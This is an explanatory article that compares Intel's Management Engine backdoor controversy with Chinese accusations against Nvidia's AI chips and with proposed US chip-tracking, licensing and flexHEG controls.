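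That advice did not always help. On Intel's support forum, a user called aalat1 asked for the code to unlock a Sony laptop and wrote that McAfee no longer supported the service. The encryption tied the user's files to the laptop's circuit board, so moving the drive to another machine would not recover them. Intel told the user to try McAfee again. This is one person's account, and Intel had no obvious way to confirm that the user owned the laptop. But it illustrates how a remote lock can outlast the company service meant to open it, a risk that exists even without a hostile government or attacker.

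### Flaws and intent

The AMT password flaw gave intruders the same access a backdoor would have. Passing the wrong length to a comparison function is an easy mistake, though a programmer could also have done it on purpose.

Some evidence suggests the flaw was an accident. Anyone who discovered it could use it, including against American companies and government offices, whereas an agency would normally want a backdoor that only it could use. Intel also fixed the flaw, and it paid a reward for the ME 11 flaw within about a month of the report. Intel's response is weaker evidence, since a company caught with a deliberate backdoor would probably also call it a mistake and fix it.

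Intel holds the key that signs the ME's firmware, so it could gain hidden access without planting a flaw. It could sign a version with an extra function, and the ME would run it if Intel could get it onto a PC. The number of past flaws is therefore weak evidence of what Intel could do in future.

No researcher is known to have publicly demonstrated a deliberate backdoor in the ME. This is stronger evidence against one than it was before 2017, because Ermolov and Goryachy gained access to the boot code and debugging functions and did not report finding one. However, they looked at only one generation of the ME.

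## How the suspicion reached AI chips: accusations, denials and proposed designs

On 16 October 2024 the Cybersecurity Association of China urged the government to review Intel's products and called the ME a backdoor. AFP's *Chinese cybersecurity association recommends review of Intel products sold in country* (2024) described the association as an industry group with close links to the Chinese government. Nine months later, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, over alleged backdoors in one of its products.

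### The accusation against Intel

The association's text, which Kankan News published in full, covers topics from game crashes to Intel's policy on suppliers in Xinjiang. Its passage on the ME repeats Damien Zammit's view that the engine is a backdoor and describes the 2017 AMT password flaw. It then describes the HAP bit, an undocumented setting that stops most of the ME.

The association wrote that if the NSA used the bit to switch off the ME on its own machines while all other Intel processors ran the ME by default, the agency would have an ideal environment for surveillance, in which it alone was protected and everyone else was "naked". Lyons reported a stronger version in The Register, writing that the association had accused Intel of embedding the backdoor as part of an NSA "next-generation security defense system", and paraphrasing it as claiming that this "allowed" the surveillance.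 In the Chinese text, the phrase about a defence system describes the High Assurance Platform programme, not the ME, and the sentence about surveillance begins with "if".

Part of the argument holds up. The 2017 flaws showed that a working ME can put a PC at risk, and until August of that year some government users could have had a protection unknown to the public. But wanting protection from a weakness is different from being able to exploit it. The NSA would have had reason to want the HAP bit whether or not it had a secret way into the ME.

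The claim that only the NSA had protection was also out of date. By 2024 the bit had been public for seven years, and several companies sold PCs with the ME disabled. The association also repeated Zammit's statement that users cannot disable the ME, just before describing the switch that mostly disables it.

The association's better-documented complaint was about servers. Many have a baseboard management controller (BMC), a separate chip that lets administrators restart the machine or reinstall its operating system remotely. The association found that Intel's last firmware update for one server board, from December 2022, still contained a March 2014 version of a web server program. Anyone with the update can check this. The outdated program is evidence of careless maintenance, although the association put it under a heading that accused Intel of monitoring users.

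The association also complained that Intel had received US subsidies and had cut off supplies to the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. These political grievances give it a motive to interpret the evidence as unfavorably to Intel as possible, but they don't make its technical claims false.

Intel told AFP in general terms that security had "long been a top priority" and that it would work with the authorities to clarify any questions. In China it added that it had operated there for nearly 40 years and obeyed the law, according to DoNews' *Accused of having product network security risks, Intel Corporation responds* (2024). Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported at the end of July 2025 that the government had taken no substantial action against Intel (*China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, 2025). By contrast, the regulator took less than two months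 to rule that the US memory-chip maker Micron had failed its 2023 review.

### The summons of Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), told Nvidia to explain the risk of vulnerabilities and backdoors in its H20 chip and to submit supporting documents. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with US export restrictions. The US government blocked its sale to China in April 2025 but relented about two weeks before the CAC's demand, as Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*.

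The CAC cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported AI chips, and unnamed US experts who, it said, had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. In Geopolitechs's translation of the statement, the CAC did not identify any firmware function, test or incident. This is weaker than the case against Intel, which was based on named researchers' findings and a catalogued flaw. Lawmakers were still asking for tracking features, so existing chips may well have lacked them.

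The claim about tracking had some support. A few months earlier, US congressman Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, had told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's products. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Foster also wanted future rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, but that proposal did not show that the H20 could be shut down remotely.

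A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law. According to Geopolitechs, it might lead to a formal security review, which could stop government agencies and state-owned companies from buying the chip.

### Nvidia's denial, and its choice of precedent

Nvidia denied the allegation the same day and published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in August 2025. The reply denies both hidden access and remote disabling, whereas Intel's earlier denial addressed only backdoors. Nvidia also argued that nobody should add such functions, because a kill switch would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit and a "permanent flaw beyond user control". It compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

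Nvidia cited the Clipper chip, which the NSA introduced in 1993, as a precedent. The chip encrypted communications but let the government obtain the keys through a system called key escrow. Researchers found serious flaws in the system, and Nvidia argued that the mere existence of government access had undermined users' confidence.

Clipper is a good precedent for an argument against new laws, because the government announced the access openly and people could debate it. It helps little in judging whether a chip already contains something its maker has not disclosed. The ME is a better precedent for that question, and a less favorable one for Nvidia. Intel had also denied building backdoors, and outsiders later found the HAP bit in its firmware. The bit turned out to help owners, but they could not have learned of it from Intel's denial.

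Neither side compared the ME with AI chips. The association's 2024 text covers PC and server processors and does not mention AI chips, while the CAC's statement and Nvidia's reply do not mention the ME. Geopolitechs comes closest, because it lists the call for a review of Intel as background to the Nvidia summons, but it treats both as episodes in China's regulation of US chip companies and does not compare the hardware. The case for treating the ME as a precedent therefore has to rest on the technical facts.

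### What the Chip Security Act would require

Foster and the Republican Bill Huizenga introduced the proposal that alarmed the CAC, the Chip Security Act, in the House of Representatives in May 2025. The bill is meant to catch smuggling. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that large-scale smuggling undermines US export controls and that location verification has become a key proposal for enforcing them.

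*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The department would choose among options that include periodic inspections of the buyer's site, statements from companies and location checks over a network.

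Inspections alone could satisfy that requirement, so it does not call for any power to disable a chip. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that it may be too weak even to catch smugglers, because a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move its chips first.

The network check is the option closest to what China fears. In one common design, a server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. The signature prevents a different machine from answering, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. The talk *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential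 Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025) describes checks of this general kind, using trusted "sentinel" modules.

The industry has questioned whether any of this would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." He was speaking in an interview with MIT Technology Review, summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Still, Nvidia was by then offering a product that did part of what the bill would require.

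Supporters hope to pass the Act as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always approves. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China that committee members want in the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Whether the final text would include the Act was still undecided.

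### Fleet Intelligence, from option to requirement

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a way for data centres to monitor their graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. Nvidia described it as opt-in software that customers would install themselves. A small program on each server would send readings such as temperature and power use to an Nvidia cloud service. Nvidia promised to publish the program's source code and said the program could only read data and not change how a GPU worked. The company also repeated that its GPUs had no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors".

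The announcement presented location mainly as a way to group machines on a dashboard. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, drawing on Reuters, reported that the software could show which country a chip was in without using GPS. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling.

A year later Nvidia was promoting its Fleet Intelligence tool for exactly that purpose. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the US, so that they could prove the identity and location of their chips in US government audits. The tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was about to face questions in Congress about advanced chips reaching China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*).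 On 3 December he told senators that Nvidia had deployed the tool to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

The requirement weakens the distinction Nvidia drew in August 2025 between hardware controls and "optional software features, controlled by the user", because the software is no longer optional for these cloud companies. The software still gives Nvidia no power to stop a chip, and customers can check what it does because its source code is public. The CAC's claim that tracking technology was mature looks more plausible now than it did in July 2025, but its claim about remote shutdown has gained no comparable support.

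### How an AI chip compares with the Management Engine

Nvidia's GPUs resemble the ME most closely in their firmware. They contain small management processors that run firmware that Nvidia signs and distributes without source code. Nvidia has published the source of much of its Linux driver, but the driver runs on the server's main processor, and the firmware inside the GPU remains closed.

Nvidia also controls the keys used to verify its firmware. Fleet Intelligence can check recent GPUs for tampered firmware, a process called attestation. According to Nvidia, the GPU measures its own firmware and signs the result with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. An Nvidia service then compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia produced when it built the firmware. A pass confirms that the GPU is running the firmware Nvidia released but, like Intel's signature on the ME, doesn't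 show what that firmware can do. Fleet Intelligence doesn't offer attestation on Nvidia's older Hopper generation, which includes the H20.

The ME and a GPU differ more in how an outside command could reach them. The ME can use a PC's network hardware directly, and people connect laptops to many different networks. A GPU normally reaches the outside world only through its server, and a data centre can block that server's connections. David Leppik made this point in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025). He argued that in a Chinese server farm that blocked remote connections, remote management technology would either do nothing or disable the chip entirely, depending on how its designers had programmed it to respond when it received no outside signal.

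A firewall is therefore a good defence against a chip that stops when it receives an order, but useless against one that stops unless it receives permission to continue. It might also miss a trigger hidden in the data that a chip processes, although the CAC offered no evidence of one. The server that houses the GPU may also have its own BMC, which resembles AMT more than anything on the GPU does and needs separate protection.

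A company with thousands of identical GPUs can check for hidden functions by isolating some of them for months, recording all their traffic and seeing whether they keep working. Few PC owners could do that with the ME. The test would reveal a chip that needs regular permission to run, but not a dormant function triggered by a command that nobody sends during the test. GPU owners are not much better placed than PC owners to find such a function.

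### Licences that expire

Some researchers and lawmakers want AI chips that need regular permission, with the rules set out openly. James Petrie, a researcher on AI hardware, described a version called offline licensing in 2024. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The chip stores a public key belonging to the licensing authority and a protected record of how much use it has left.
2. The authority signs a licence for that particular chip, covering a fixed period or amount of computation.
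3. The operator loads the licence, if necessary from a USB stick, and the chip checks the signature.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or runs much more slowly until it receives a new licence.

With an expiring licence, nobody has to send the chip a command or know where it is. A smuggler could keep the chip behind a firewall, but it would still lose its value when the licence ran out. Slowing the chip at that point, rather than stopping it, would do less harm to an honest customer whose renewal arrives late.

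A smuggler might try to reinstall older GPU firmware that didn't check licences, much as attackers could put vulnerable firmware back on the ME. Petrie's design therefore needs hardware that blocks downgrades. It also needs an authority that keeps operating, unlike Intel's Anti-Theft service.

An expiring licence is a kill switch, because the authority can stop the chip by withholding renewal, but it is not a backdoor if the buyer knows about it. Foster has favoured the idea since at least 2025, and told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a bill in the new year requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs. His plan for a separate, stricter bill is further evidence that the Chip Security Act would not require them.

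### flexHEG

In 2025, Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, a control meant to be trusted by those subject to it. An extra processor beside the AI chip would monitor its work and enforce agreed rules, such as a limit on how much computation goes into training one model. A protective enclosure around both would detect or resist tampering. The design and code would be open, so that a buyer, a rival government or an independent laboratory could look for hidden functions.

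This addresses the main complaint about the ME, that owners must rely on a company's word about code they can't read. The extra processor could check compliance with the rules locally, without sending the customer's data abroad. It could also require several parties to approve any change to the rules, so that neither the US government nor the manufacturer could add a shutdown command alone.

Publishing a design would not settle everything, because an auditor could approve it and still not know whether the factory followed it. Buyers could take apart a random sample of chips and compare the circuits with the plans, but this is slow and expensive, and it destroys the chips. The enclosure would also have to withstand tampering by owners who physically hold the hardware and, in some cases, have the resources of a government. Offline licensing could come sooner because Petrie designed it to work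 through a firmware update on chips that already have the right security features.

### Permission as political leverage

Even a flawless and fully public mechanism gives power to whoever decides when chips may run. Chinese regulators already consider this kind of risk. Their security reviews weigh the chance that political, diplomatic or trade disputes will disrupt supply, according to *China's cybersecurity association calls for national security investigation of Intel products* (Geopolitechs, 2024). Nvidia, which wants to keep selling its chips abroad, raises the related objection that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology" and harm US economic and security interests.

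Supporters can reply that export controls already give the US leverage, and that the US might permit sales it would otherwise ban if the chips needed licences. But licences would also give the US leverage over chips a buyer already owns. When the US stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, Chinese companies could keep using the ones they had. If those chips had needed a new US licence every month, the same decision could have shut them down or slowed them within weeks.
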